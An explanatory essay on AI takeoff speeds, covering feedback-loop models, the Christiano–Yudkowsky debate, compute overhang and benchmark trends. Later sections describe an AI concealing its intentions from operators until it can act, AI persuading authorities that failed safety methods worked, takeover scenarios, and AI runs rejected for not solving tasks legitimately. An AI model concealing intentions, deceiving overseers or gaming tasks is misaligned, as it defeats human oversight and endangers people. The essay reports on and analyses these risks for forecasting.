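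The prediction of rapid growth doesn't depend on one elaborate model, which is some reassurance, but the models could still share a mistake. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, trusts the group's model less for takeoff than for arrival dates, because few people have studied what happens once AI does the research. He thinks settling how to model takeoff matters more at this stage than measuring any one parameter.

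### What slows the loop

The parameter r already accounts for diminishing returns, but forecasters have sometimes forgotten them. The model behind the arrival dates in AI 2027 was implicitly built so that if AI doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. But faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, so growth slows again unless the workforce keeps expanding. The AI Futures Project corrected this and lowered its estimate of how much early AI helps, which together delayed its median date for a superhuman coder by about two years.

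As the number of researchers grows, they also duplicate more work and wait more often for one another's results. Suppose that doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies useful effort by only 2^λ, where λ is between 0 and 1. Each doubling of S then takes 2^(1/r − λ) times as long as the last. If r is 1.4 and λ is 0.5, each doubling takes 16% longer than the one before, and ten of them take 64 months instead of 14. The doublings now slow down instead of speeding up, but the curve is just as smooth.

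Davidson ranks this penalty for parallel work as the third most important influence on the speed of takeoff, after the computing power AGI needs and the gap between that and the computing power needed for AI that can do 20% of tasks. Alexander tried different values in the model's online version and found that an extreme penalty, or an extreme shortage of whatever AI labour can't replace, eliminates the explosion. He doubts that real economies have such extreme values. But no economy has ever had 100 million disembodied researchers, so past experience is a weak guide.

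A lack of computing power for experiments could slow progress even more. The sceptics whom Astral Codex Ten describes think that the first few thousand AI researchers would do all the work that doesn't require another long training run or a new chip factory, leaving the other millions with nothing to do. In the most extreme version of this view, additional researchers contribute nothing, so λ is 0. If r is still 1.4 and the first doubling still takes three months, the ten doublings would take about 55 years.

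That exact outcome is unlikely because computing power will probably keep growing. Lifland also thinks that companies with vast amounts of AI labour could turn to research that needs fewer experiments. Still, the formula gives 14 months, five years or 55 years from the same starting pace, depending only on how much more research a larger AI workforce can get done. Anyone who forecasts a one-year takeoff needs a reason to think that experiments won't delay it.

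Some research tasks may also remain beyond AI. In Davidson's model, AI that can do a share x of the tasks multiplies research output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)^3. The lower figure assumes that AI does as much work on each of its tasks as people do on each of theirs. The higher figure assumes unlimited AI labour and uses Davidson's best guess at how far extra work on some tasks can make up for a shortage on others. Output therefore rises by a factor of 2 to 8 if AI does half of the tasks, and by a factor of 10 to 1,000 if it does 90%. If AI never gets past 90%, output cannot rise more than a thousandfold, however many copies are run.

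AI that could do all the thinking would still need physical equipment. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs without any new equipment could speed up hardware research about a hundredfold but raise world economic output only about sixfold.

The time it takes to train a model also slows the loop. If a company retrains its AI only once every three months, the AI researchers gain nothing from their discoveries until the next retraining, when all the discoveries take effect together. If r is 1.4 and S would at first double in three months without this delay, the AI becomes a thousand times as efficient only at the eighth retraining, after 24 months instead of 14.

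But progress also becomes lumpier, because faster researchers make more discoveries in the three months between retrainings. The first retraining makes the AI 1.7 times as efficient, the fourth 2.2 times and the eighth 5.7 times. Each step is only moderately larger than the one before, so the takeoff is still fairly smooth, but to people outside the company the last release would look very different from the first.

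### What makes progress jump

Apart from training time, these brakes stretch or compress the curve but leave it smooth. Whether there is a jump depends more on how large single discoveries are. In the case where r is 0.7, the ten doublings last 160 months. Suppose that after the fifth doubling somebody has an idea that makes the software eight times as efficient overnight, and that research then continues as if the sixth, seventh and eighth doublings had happened in the usual way. The idea saves 55 months. The takeoff now contains an eightfold jump but still lasts almost nine years, while the smooth path with r = 1.4 lasts 14 months.

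Alexander describes a long dispute over how likely such ideas are. The researchers around Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think that someone might invent a kind of AI that works far better than deep learning, the method behind current systems. Forecasts based on how much computing power current methods need would then be worthless. Their best-known example is human evolution. Chimpanzees and early humans seem to have been capable of similar things, yet modern humans went to the moon. Davidson finds the specific arguments for a jump unconvincing, but he can't use his model to rule one out, because the model assumes there won't be one.

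A company can also cause a jump by suddenly using computing power that already exists. Davidson estimated that the largest training run's share of the world's computing power could grow to 1,000 to 10,000 times its level at the time, though he expected this room for growth to shrink to between 10 and 100 times by 2030. In his model, the share roughly triples every year once investors and governments realise how much AI is worth, which is one of the main reasons some of his simulated takeoffs last less than a year. That growth is steep but steady, whereas a company that found a way to use a hundred times as many chips in its next training run would cause a jump with the same hardware.

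Kokotajlo suspects that takeoff could be extremely fast if AGI arrives late. By then, a great deal of computing power would be available, and the first methods to reach AGI would probably use it inefficiently. A few improvements to those methods could bring large gains without more chips.

Thresholds inside the research process can have a similar effect. If AI does 90% of research tasks and a new version can do the remaining 10%, research no longer has to wait for people and may suddenly become more than ten times faster. Software efficiency then rises much more steeply from its existing level, so a chart of ability shows a sharp bend rather than the jump seen in research speed.

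To reach his own forecast, Davidson adjusted the model's results separately for delays and jumps. He lengthened takeoff by about 30% because companies need time to put AI to work, move staff to new tasks and gather data. He also estimated about a 6% chance of a substantial jump around the human level, meaning more than ten years of progress at the previous rate happening at once. Mostly because of that possibility, he raised the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year by about ten percentage points.

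## Why a smoother takeoff might arrive sooner

AI systems can speed up research long before they can do all of it, so the research feedback loop affects when AGI arrives as well as what happens afterwards. If AI is useless for research until one last breakthrough, people have to do all the work up to that point themselves, which takes longer. A "slow" takeoff could therefore reach superintelligence before a "fast" one.

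Christiano argued in his 2018 post that "slower takeoff means faster progress". He thought people who expect a slow takeoff and people who expect a fast one disagreed mostly about the years before superintelligence, not about what would follow it. People who expect a fast takeoff think that weaker AI systems will matter little compared with the first real AGI, so the world will look fairly normal until somebody builds it. Christiano expected weaker systems to have transformed the world by then. He concluded that AI would change the world more, and earlier, if takeoff was slow. He and Yudkowsky later argued over the sentence stating this conclusion in a published chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021).

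Taken literally, that sentence is about AI's effects, which could come sooner even if superintelligence did not. A stronger claim, made in 2022, is that for any given difficulty of AGI, a gradual takeoff brings AGI itself sooner. Useful AI speeds up research directly. It also earns money, which attracts investors and talented people and pays for more computing power. As AI takes over other jobs, more people can work on developing it.

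Research spending has a lot of room to grow. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson estimates that AI able to do 20% of cognitive work could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy. When he wrote, the world was spending roughly $20 billion a year on AI software research and $100 billion on hardware research.

### The same research in half the time

The 2022 argument includes a graph of the pace of AI research over time. The area under the curve up to any date is the amount of research done by then. If AGI takes the same amount of research in two worlds, the areas up to AGI must be equal, so the world with the higher curve reaches AGI first.

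Suppose AGI requires as much research as people would do in 40 years at today's pace, which we can call 1. In the sudden world, AI doesn't speed up research before AGI, so the pace stays at 1 and AGI arrives in year 40. In the gradual world, AI raises the pace steadily from 1 today to 3 in year 20. The pace averages 2 over those 20 years, which is enough to complete the 40 years of research, so AGI arrives in year 20. Even if superintelligence took another five years in the gradual world and only a day in the sudden one, superintelligence would still arrive fifteen years earlier in the gradual world.

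The gradual takeoff is also much longer, but it ends earlier because it starts so much earlier. If it begins when AI has made research 50% faster, which happens in year 5, it has already been under way for 15 years when AGI arrives.

Davidson's model has the same trade-off. With the difficulty of AGI held fixed, he found that making takeoff two years shorter delays AGI by about three years. Takeoff, which he starts counting when AI can do 20% of cognitive work, therefore begins about five years later. The same reasoning made him think AGI before 2060 would be harder to avoid than he had supposed, because the world would have to reach 2040 without building any AI good enough to bring about AGI within the next two decades by helping with research or attracting investment.

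Alexander gives a rough size for the effect in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. Cotra's earlier forecast, which left out the research feedback loop, put human-level AI in 2052, while Davidson's, which included it, put it in 2043. Alexander considers the nine-year difference a reasonable correction for adding the loop. But Davidson also had research spending accelerate as AGI approached, so AI's own research doesn't account for all nine years.

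AI already gives researchers some help. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* cites surveys of employees at the AI company Anthropic, whose estimates of how much AI sped up their coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Employees probably overestimate the benefit. A METR study found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thinks that is too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo estimates a speedup of 2 times. Coding is only part of research, so the overall effect is smaller. If coding were half of the work and became twice as fast, research as a whole would speed up by a third.

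Anthropic's annualised revenue also grew about tenfold a year for several years, according to the same update. AI is already useful, which rules out a world where it stays useless until the final breakthrough, but its usefulness could still stall well short of AGI.

### What "all else being equal" leaves open

Alexander draws the gradual and sudden curves on the same axes, with the gradual one higher at every point. He says that, in this sense, a "slow" takeoff will necessarily be faster than a "fast" one, but this is true only if the sudden jump comes late enough.

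Yudkowsky had raised this objection to Christiano in 2021. He called Christiano's phrasing disingenuous because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI to have a large impact later, counting from today. They expect it earlier only relative to when superintelligence becomes achievable, and that date depends on one's beliefs about how intelligence scales. On the graph Yudkowsky considered correct, the slow curve starts to rise shortly before the fast one peaks, and reaches its own peak afterwards.

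Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a sudden takeoff are also reasons to think that AGI may take less research. He thinks human evolution shows that a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain can produce a mind that can handle vastly more kinds of problems. If a similar change is available to AI designers, they might find it before weaker systems have had much effect on the economy. Someone who believes this could think that AGI needs only 12 years of research at today's pace. AGI would then arrive in year 12 with no help from AI, eight years earlier than in the gradual world.

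Yudkowsky's objection shows that we can't infer when people expect takeoff from how gradual they expect it to be. One person can consistently expect a sudden takeoff next week, and another a gradual one between 2150 and 2200. The objection doesn't refute the equal-areas argument, because that argument compares two worlds where AGI takes the same amount of research.

Davidson's results fit both sides. In his model, a longer takeoff goes with an earlier AGI if the difficulty of AGI is held fixed. But the easier AGI is, the shorter the takeoff, because the gap is smaller between AI that can do 20% of cognitive work and AI that can do all of it. He found it hard to get a takeoff longer than ten years unless training AGI took at least 10^38 operations with 2020 algorithms, a hundred times his median estimate. So if two people use his model and disagree mainly about how hard AGI is, the one who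 expects it sooner will also expect a shorter takeoff.

"Difficulty" is ambiguous as well. One critic of the 2022 argument proposed a case that can be illustrated with round numbers. In both worlds, researchers without any help from AI would build a system halfway to AGI in year 20. In the sudden world, the same breakthrough takes them all the way to AGI, so AGI also arrives in year 20. In the gradual world, the second half would take until year 30 without AI, but early AI systems help with the research, so AGI arrives in year 25. AGI has the same abilities in both worlds but arrives five years later in the gradual one.

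This is a counterexample if "difficulty" means the level of ability that AGI must reach. But the equal-areas argument depends on difficulty meaning the amount of research needed. In that sense the two worlds differ in difficulty, because the second half of the rise in ability takes ten years of work in the gradual world and none in the sudden one.

Another critic pointed out that extra investment brings AGI closer only if researchers can use it. Suppose half the rise in pace in the gradual world comes from money and half from AI doing research. If the field already has all the money it can use, the pace rises by only 0.05 a year, and AGI arrives in about year 25 instead of year 20. If AI can't help either, for instance because all progress depends on slow experiments, AGI arrives in year 40 in both worlds.

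AGI arrives sooner if AI speeds up research early, whether or not progress is smooth. Suppose AGI would take 40 years of work without AI's help. If someone invents an AI research assistant in year 10 that makes the whole field six times as fast overnight, the remaining 30 years of work take five, and AGI arrives in year 15. That is earlier than in the gradual world, despite the jump. Conversely, AI could improve without a jump for decades and still be of no use to researchers until 39 of the 40 years of work were done. AGI would then arrive in year 39 at the earliest.

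The argument therefore holds only in a modest form. If AGI takes a fixed amount of research, then the more AI speeds up that research along the way, the sooner AGI arrives. This is almost obvious, but it is a reason not to treat useful early systems as a sign that AGI is far off.

The surviving version of the argument also doesn't depend on economic growth. A company whose systems improve very quickly might not turn each one into a product when a much better one is months away. Research would speed up while world output hardly grew. AGI could then arrive early because weaker systems helped build it, and the takeoff could still be "fast" by Christiano's doubling rule.

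### Whether an early start makes takeoff longer

Some people argue in the other direction, from when AGI arrives to how gradual the takeoff will be. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many at the company thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) reconstructs the reasoning behind this view. Its two authors don't work at OpenAI and don't fully accept the case, but found it stronger than they had expected.

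People who favor an early start concede that a long, smooth takeoff that began later would be safer still, since it would leave more time beforehand. But they argue that the same long takeoff may not be available later, mainly because of "compute overhang", the existing computing power that AI companies aren't yet using to train their systems. Suppose the first AGI needs a million chips. If the world has two million, the company that built it can at most double its chips before it has to wait for factories to make more. If the world has 200 million, a company with enough money could use 200 times as many chips for its next system, and AI's abilities might leap.

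The other reason is coordination. In 2023 only a handful of companies led the field, all of them Western, and most at least professed concern about the dangers. They might have found it easier to agree to slow down during a takeoff than a larger and more varied group would later. The case also assumes that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can experiment on powerful systems and governments tend to regulate things that already exist. If so, accepting an earlier AGI in exchange for a longer takeoff could be sensible.

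The weakest part of the argument is the claim that there is less overhang now than there will be later. If AGI arrives very soon, companies will not yet have pushed their use of computing power to the limit, so they could still expand suddenly onto existing chips. Overhang grows with time only if the world's stock of chips grows faster than the amount companies use for training, and a race between companies would make that amount grow faster. Governments could also limit the stock, since chip production relies on a fragile supply chain and a few countries could slow it down for everyone.

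A ban on large training runs is the clearest case in which delay creates an overhang, because chips keep improving while nobody is allowed to use them for the biggest systems. One reader of the 2023 case guessed that better chips and better algorithms contribute about equally to progress. On that guess, if algorithms stood still during a six-month pause, chips would still provide half of the usual progress, and companies would make up about three months once the pause ended. The world would gain six months before takeoff and lose three during it. Whether the pause would help overall depends on how much more valuable the months during takeoff are, and on whether algorithms would really stand still.

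Coordination has become harder since 2023. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* reports that the best Chinese systems were about four months behind the American ones on one broad measure of ability, though the real gap may be larger. An agreement among Western companies alone would therefore gain less time than it might once have.

Another reader objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because how long a takeoff lasts depends mostly on the technology. A company can decide to build AGI sooner, but if overhang turns out to matter little, it will have given up years of preparation and gained nothing. One of the 2023 authors agreed that companies have more control over the arrival date than over the speed of takeoff.

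In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, an early arrival tends to go with a faster takeoff. The time research speed takes to double shrinks at least as sharply as in AI 2027 in 35% of the simulations where AI becomes a superhuman coder in 2027, compared with 17% of all simulations. This is partly because AI that is good at speeding up research before that point will probably be good at it afterwards too. But the modellers also assumed that fast progress in coding tends to go with fast progress in research taste, so the result doesn't settle the matter. Kokotajlo isn't sure the correlation is right, because like Altman he expects unused computing power to pile up during a long wait.

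### Knowing one property without the others

At least three effects connect AGI's arrival date with the length of takeoff, and they don't all change the correlation in the same direction. Useful early systems make a longer takeoff arrive sooner. If AGI is easier to build, it arrives sooner and takeoff is shorter. Unused computing power makes takeoff shorter if AGI arrives after the stock has grown, but the stock may shrink first. Nobody knows which effect is strongest, so even the sign of the overall correlation is uncertain.

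The date can also change a lot while the shape stays the same. *Takeoff speeds update* put newer figures into Davidson's model, including effective compute growing about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. With these figures and an estimate of how much research AI could already do, the model predicted full automation of the economy around 2030, more than a decade earlier than Davidson's original forecast, but the new figures did not make progress less smooth.

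Smoothness doesn't determine how long takeoff lasts. Davidson gave a 15% chance that a takeoff without jumps would last less than a year and a 40% chance that it would last more than five years.

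## How smooth capability can have sudden effects

AI's abilities can improve smoothly and still have sudden effects. Davidson distinguishes a "capabilities takeoff", how quickly AI improves around the time of AGI, from an "impact takeoff", how quickly its effects on the world grow. These effects follow separate curves for economic output, physical technology, and the power of AI systems, or of the people who control them, to get their way against opposition.

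Suppose driving software has 1% fewer crashes every month for ten years, and a regulator will allow it on the roads once it crashes less often than people do. For most of those years there are no driverless lorries. Then one more 1% improvement takes the software past the limit, and haulage firms can start replacing drivers that week. A large jump in capability can also have little effect. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky points out that an AI that designed a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would do little good, because most of the delay is bureaucratic.

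### When AI output catches up with human output

Growth in world output can speed up sharply even if AI capability grows at a constant rate. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a late surge in output of this kind. Such a surge could make a gradual takeoff count as "fast" under Christiano's doubling rule, because world output might double within one year before it has completed a four-year doubling.

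Christiano answered the post with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. If human output stays at 1 and AI output, A, grows by a factor of g every year, world output first doubles within a year when 1 + gA = 2(1 + A), or when A reaches 1/(g − 2).

Suppose human output is fixed at 1 and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year starting when AI output equals human output, rising from 2 to 1 + 3 = 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was 1/81 and world output was 1.01, so world output almost doubled in those four years. This case lies on the border between "slow" and "fast". Christiano also let human output grow a little, which makes it "slow".

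If AI output grows fivefold every year, A has to reach only a third for world output to double in the next year, from 1.33 to 2.67. This takeoff is "fast" because world output rose by only a third in the four years before that. In the four years ending with the doubling, world output grows by 1%, 5%, 25% and 100%, while AI output grows fivefold each year, as it did in every earlier year.

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output compared with human output when the one-year doubling begins | Rise in world output over the previous four years | Christiano's rule |
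|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 200% | 185% | "Slow" |
| 3-fold | 100% | 98% | Borderline |
| 5-fold | 33% | 33% | "Fast" |
| 10-fold | 12.5% | 12.5% | "Fast" |

All four paths are smooth exponentials. If AI output only doubled each year, world output would never quite double within a year, because human output isn't growing, and the rule would give no result.

Revenue at the leading AI companies has been growing both slower and faster than fivefold a year. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that revenue had recently grown about 3.4-fold a year at OpenAI and tenfold at Anthropic. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had tripled in a year to over $40 billion, while Anthropic's went from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then more than tripled in three months. If total AI output grew this fast until it rivalled human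 output, takeoff in the model would be near the border of "fast" or well inside it. It is very uncertain whether growth would last that long. Revenue of $40 billion is about 0.04% of a world economy of $100 trillion, and You and Bye note that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely even double it in a year. Revenue also differs from the value that AI adds, since customers keep some of the benefit.

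### Why Christiano moved towards "fast"

Christiano gave "fast" takeoff a 30% chance in 2018. In his reply to the post he raised this to 40–50%, but he put nearly all of that on worlds close to the border between "fast" and "slow", and gave the most abrupt scenarios less than 10%. He thought AI's economic output was already more than tripling each year, which under the simple model suggested "fast" takeoff, but he expected several things to slow it down.

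The main one is complementarity, which means people and AI together produce more than the sum of what each would produce alone. For example, AI that can do only short tasks makes the people who organise long projects more productive. Christiano guessed there was perhaps a 30% chance that this effect alone would make takeoff clearly "slow".

To see how much complementarity could matter, suppose world output is 1 + A + 2√A instead of 1 + A. When AI alone could produce as much as people alone, the two together now produce four times as much as either alone, rather than twice. If A still grows fivefold a year, world output more than doubles, from 1.04 to 2.26, in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff is "slow". This example assumes strong complementarity, but Christiano thought even a modest amount would slow takeoff significantly.

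Limited computing power and duplicated work slow the research feedback loop, and they would slow this takeoff too. Part of AI's growth came from a surge in investment, and companies that already spend hundreds of billions will find it hard to keep multiplying their spending.

Reinvestment has the opposite effect, because most AI systems might work on AI research, while few people do. If half of AI's output went back into that research, progress would speed up noticeably once AI did the work of millions of people rather than billions. A few million workers are about a thousandth of the world's workforce, so in the simple model g could start rising while A was still around 0.001 and AI's contribution was too small to see in the figures for world output. Christiano also thought that extra AI systems added very little economic value at the time but would eventually add at least as much as extra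 human workers. AI's economic value could then accelerate even if its underlying abilities improved at a steady rate.

Whether a takeoff counts as "fast" or "slow" may even depend on how one values output. Suppose half of all AI systems do research that hasn't paid off yet. One statistician might value their work at what it costs, and another at what it will eventually earn. Christiano expected takeoff to be "fast" by some measures of output and "slow" by other plausible ones. He thought it would probably not be "fast" if one valued everything on Earth by its long-term worth. He most wanted to know how large AI revenue would get before AI transformed the economy. Tens of trillions of dollars would make a "slow" takeoff very likely, but with tens or hundreds of billions, the answer would depend heavily on how one values speculative investment in AGI.

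One reader replied that complementarity was too low to matter, citing Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts become the bottleneck. On this view, most of the gain arrives when AI takes over the last human steps, so the economy changes late and abruptly. The reader said they would consider a "slow" takeoff likely if they changed their mind about this.

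Small economic effects are not in themselves evidence that AI's abilities will jump. A commenter on Eli Dourado's essay *Heretical Thoughts on AI* said that someone who comes to doubt AI's economic effects should move from expecting a slow takeoff with economic consequences to expecting one without them.

### Losing control before output rises

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that people should focus on the "point of no return" instead of world output. This is the point when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Faster economic growth and the point of no return would both result from advances in AI, but perhaps from different abilities and after different delays. Anyone who expects them to arrive together needs to explain why the abilities and delays should match. Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return is reasonably likely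 to come first.

Cost is one reason. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheap enough to replace many workers, and companies then have to design and test products and build factories. A single AI that guided a political faction could be worth running even at a million dollars a day. Conquest can also be faster than industrial change. Cortés, for example, took Mexico in two years.

If its developers' safety methods had failed, an AI might only have to help persuade the authorities that the methods had worked, rather than conquer anything. Many respected people would be saying so anyway. Growth could also stay low if rival superpowers kept their best AI to themselves.

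Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Its growth picked up only around 1850. A commenter objected that growth before the Industrial Revolution, at 0.14% a year, was already fast by older standards. At that rate output doubles in 500 years, and it would have risen about 4,000-fold from 5000 BC to AD 1000. The usual estimates are closer to fiftyfold, which implies about half that rate. Some acceleration may therefore have come before the conquests, which weakens the precedent, but people in 1700 would hardly have noticed growth of 0.14% a year.

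Christiano's doubling rule can also mislead in either direction. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, inventors build robots and driverless cars years before anyone deploys them widely. Many competing AI systems exist, smaller failures give warning, and everyone is alarmed about AI before it becomes powerful enough to take control. Then AI research accelerates, and economic growth goes from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%. This takeoff counts as "fast" under the rule, even though people saw it coming.

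In another scenario, a government takes over its country's large computing centres and suddenly builds an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AGI is too expensive to transform the economy but clever enough to neutralise its opponents. World output then doubles over four years before it doubles in one, because computing power is scarce and the AGI still has to get around restrictions. This takeoff is "slow" by the rule, but people lose control before they can take the four-year doubling as a warning.

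Kokotajlo would rather judge takeoff by what the world is like just before the point of no return, for example whether many AI projects are close to the frontier. He says Christiano still expects growth to accelerate first, partly because AI products could reach users much faster than earlier inventions.

### Small causes with large consequences

Yudkowsky expects the gap between ability and output to be even wider. In his main scenario the economy grows at an ordinary rate, about 5% a year, until AI abruptly kills everyone. He thinks regulation and slow adoption will keep world output on trend until some AI can act without anyone's permission.

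In his discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky granted that weaker systems would come before superintelligence but denied that their effects would be nearly as large. A small change in technology can produce a large change in ability, and a small change in ability can produce a large change in effects. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, added only a few innovations to earlier AI techniques but broke the trend in Go. Yudkowsky also asked where to find the company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and 10% of Amazon's market value.

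His example from physics is the first nuclear reactor, a pile built in a squash court at the University of Chicago. An hour before the pile could sustain a chain reaction, it was already close to doing so. Whether the reaction grows or dies out depends on the multiplication factor, the average number of neutrons in each generation for every neutron in the last. Starting from a million neutrons, a factor of 0.999 leaves about 45 after 10,000 generations, while a factor of 1.001 gives about 22 billion.

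But crossing such a threshold need not be sudden in calendar time. With a factor of 1.001, the number of neutrons rises by only 0.1 per cent per generation. It rises quickly because each generation lasts a fraction of a second. If a generation took three months, the number would take about 170 years to double. The returns parameter r has a similar threshold at 1, above which successive doublings of software efficiency get faster and below which they get slower. But if the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take 31 months when r is 0.99 and 29 months when it is 1.01. A feedback loop just past the threshold at first behaves much like one just short of it. How sudden the change is depends on how far past the threshold the loop gets and how long each round takes.

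Yudkowsky's other main example, which doesn't depend on a feedback loop, is an AI that can hide the meaning of its actions from its operators. While it can hide only 95% of that meaning, it has a reason to behave, because the operators would catch it if it didn't. It loses that reason once it is certain it can hide everything. If this ability improved by half a percentage point a month, for ten months the operators would see an AI that did nothing wrong, and then its behaviour would change completely. Yudkowsky thinks the AI could go from 95% to complete concealment in as little as two hours.

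Christiano replied that a slightly weaker system would have acted first. If the dangerous AI could improve itself explosively within a day, he said, then years earlier another system could have done it within a month, and that system would have exploded first. He also expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were. He thought it would be strange for AI to matter only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds, because an AI that took a year to double them would already rival people.

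This reply is compatible with a short takeoff. Christiano suggested that once AI had doubled the speed of the whole field of AI research, the next doubling might take six months, the one after that three months, and so on, which adds up to a year. He also conceded that an abrupt takeoff would be very likely if people couldn't or wouldn't use AI in AI research and then one day started.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepted that an AI catastrophe could well look like an abrupt coup, with little chance to resist. He thought that once AI was having a large impact, the world would probably become unrecognisable within years rather than decades, and that it might take only months. But he rejected the idea that weaker AI would matter little beforehand. He argued that by the time AI could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, earlier systems would already have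 transformed research or killed people in more ordinary ways. He also did not expect AI to hide its abilities until it had a chance to strike, because developers constantly train it to do impressive things, and this training selects against systems that hold back.

That is a good answer to the claim that a powerful AI would seem incapable until it struck. It is less convincing against the concealment example, because an AI could do impressive work for years and hide only its intentions.

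Yudkowsky also complained that people who say there will be mediocre self-improving AI before there is great self-improving AI tend to imagine that "before" means five years, when it could mean five days. Smooth progress is compatible with either, so Christiano needs a further argument about pace to show that the weaker systems will have time to change the world.

### Centuries of technology in a few years

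Physical technology can lag behind AI's abilities and then catch up abruptly. In the Planned Obsolescence post *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra imagines that AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of science in 2028. On the "fast" view, AI's cognitive abilities would rise rapidly but smoothly from 2026 through 2029. Progress in physical technology, which Cotra measures in years of progress per calendar year, would barely speed up at first and then shoot up. Cotra thinks physical technology better illustrates how takeoff will feel to people outside AI companies.

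By this measure, even a "slow" takeoff lasts only years. Suppose physical technology makes two years' worth of progress in the first year, then four, eight, sixteen and thirty-two in the next four. That is 62 years' worth of progress in five years, with just over half of it in the last year. Many sceptics expect far less. Some think AGI would only keep economic growth in the richest countries at 2% for a while longer, or add half a percentage point to it.

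Faster technological progress also makes any lead in AI more powerful. Suppose one country stays six months ahead of its rival in AI, and both turn AI into weapons equally well. At the old pace of progress, its weapons are half a year more advanced. If each calendar year brings ten years of progress at the old pace, they are five years more advanced, and if it brings 400 years, they are two centuries more advanced. Cotra thinks a lead of centuries in weapons would probably let a country impose its will on everyone else.

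## What measurements show about smoothness and pace

Suppose an index of AI ability has been rising by 15 points a year, and then it rises by 30 points in one year. A single release may have added 15 points at once while progress otherwise kept its old pace, or the pace may have doubled without any release standing out from the ones around it. The following year's gain should return to 15 points if the extra rise came from a single release, and stay at 30 if the pace doubled.

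If the pace of AI progress has doubled without a sudden jump, progress is as continuous as before, but anyone who takes "continuous" to mean "slow" will expect each later milestone to take twice as long as it does. Distinguishing a faster pace from a jump requires scores from during the year as well as the year's total gain.

### A steeper line since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on many tests of AI into one number. Epoch AI fitted straight lines through the scores of models that set a record when they came out. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, first appeared in September 2024. Since then the record has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this ability.

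The new line also starts 4.7 points above the old one, a small step equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. Individual models deviated more. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored about 8 points above the old line, which put it roughly sixteen months ahead. That is far less than the ten years AI Impacts requires to count a discontinuity. From o1's release until June 2026, no record beat the previous one by more than 3.2 points, or about twelve weeks of progress at the new rate.

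The size and date of the change depend on the analysis. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that the pace rose in April 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15. This was a 1.9-fold increase, compared with 2.3-fold in the later analysis. The earlier analysis went back to models from December 2021, whose scores are very uncertain. In both, AI has improved about twice as fast since 2024, and neither shows a jump of more than a year or two.

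The best models of late 2026 are ahead of even the steeper line. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11, 2026. The line reaches 168 when extended to that week, and Epoch AI's 90% range for the next record runs from 164.5 to 174.1. The model is about five months ahead of the trend and barely inside the range. Epoch AI reported a week later that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. These scores could be luck, a second small step or the start of a still steeper line, and two models are too few to tell which.

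### Tasks measured in human hours

METR measures AI's abilities by the length of the tasks it can do. The organisation times human experts on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of the tasks it is expected to complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take human experts. A system with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes to do a task that takes an expert two hours.

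On METR's first set of tasks, the horizon grew smoothly from 2019 to 2025, doubling about every seven months. In January 2026 METR (2026) released version 1.1, which has more long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days on this version, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. At that pace the horizon grows about sevenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier pace. Some of the difference may come from the new tasks, because METR found that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks.

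Time horizons are much less useful for detecting jumps. In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached a horizon of 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, which was two months old. Understanding AI points out that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is about 3.7 doublings above the bottom, or sixteen months of progress at the current rate. An error that large could easily hide a real jump of half a year, and could also entirely account for an apparent jump like this one.

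The uncertainty is worst for the longest tasks. When METR released version 1.1, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. Metavert adds that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the AI runs first counted as successes because the AI had not solved the task legitimately. METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable and has no estimate for several recent models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

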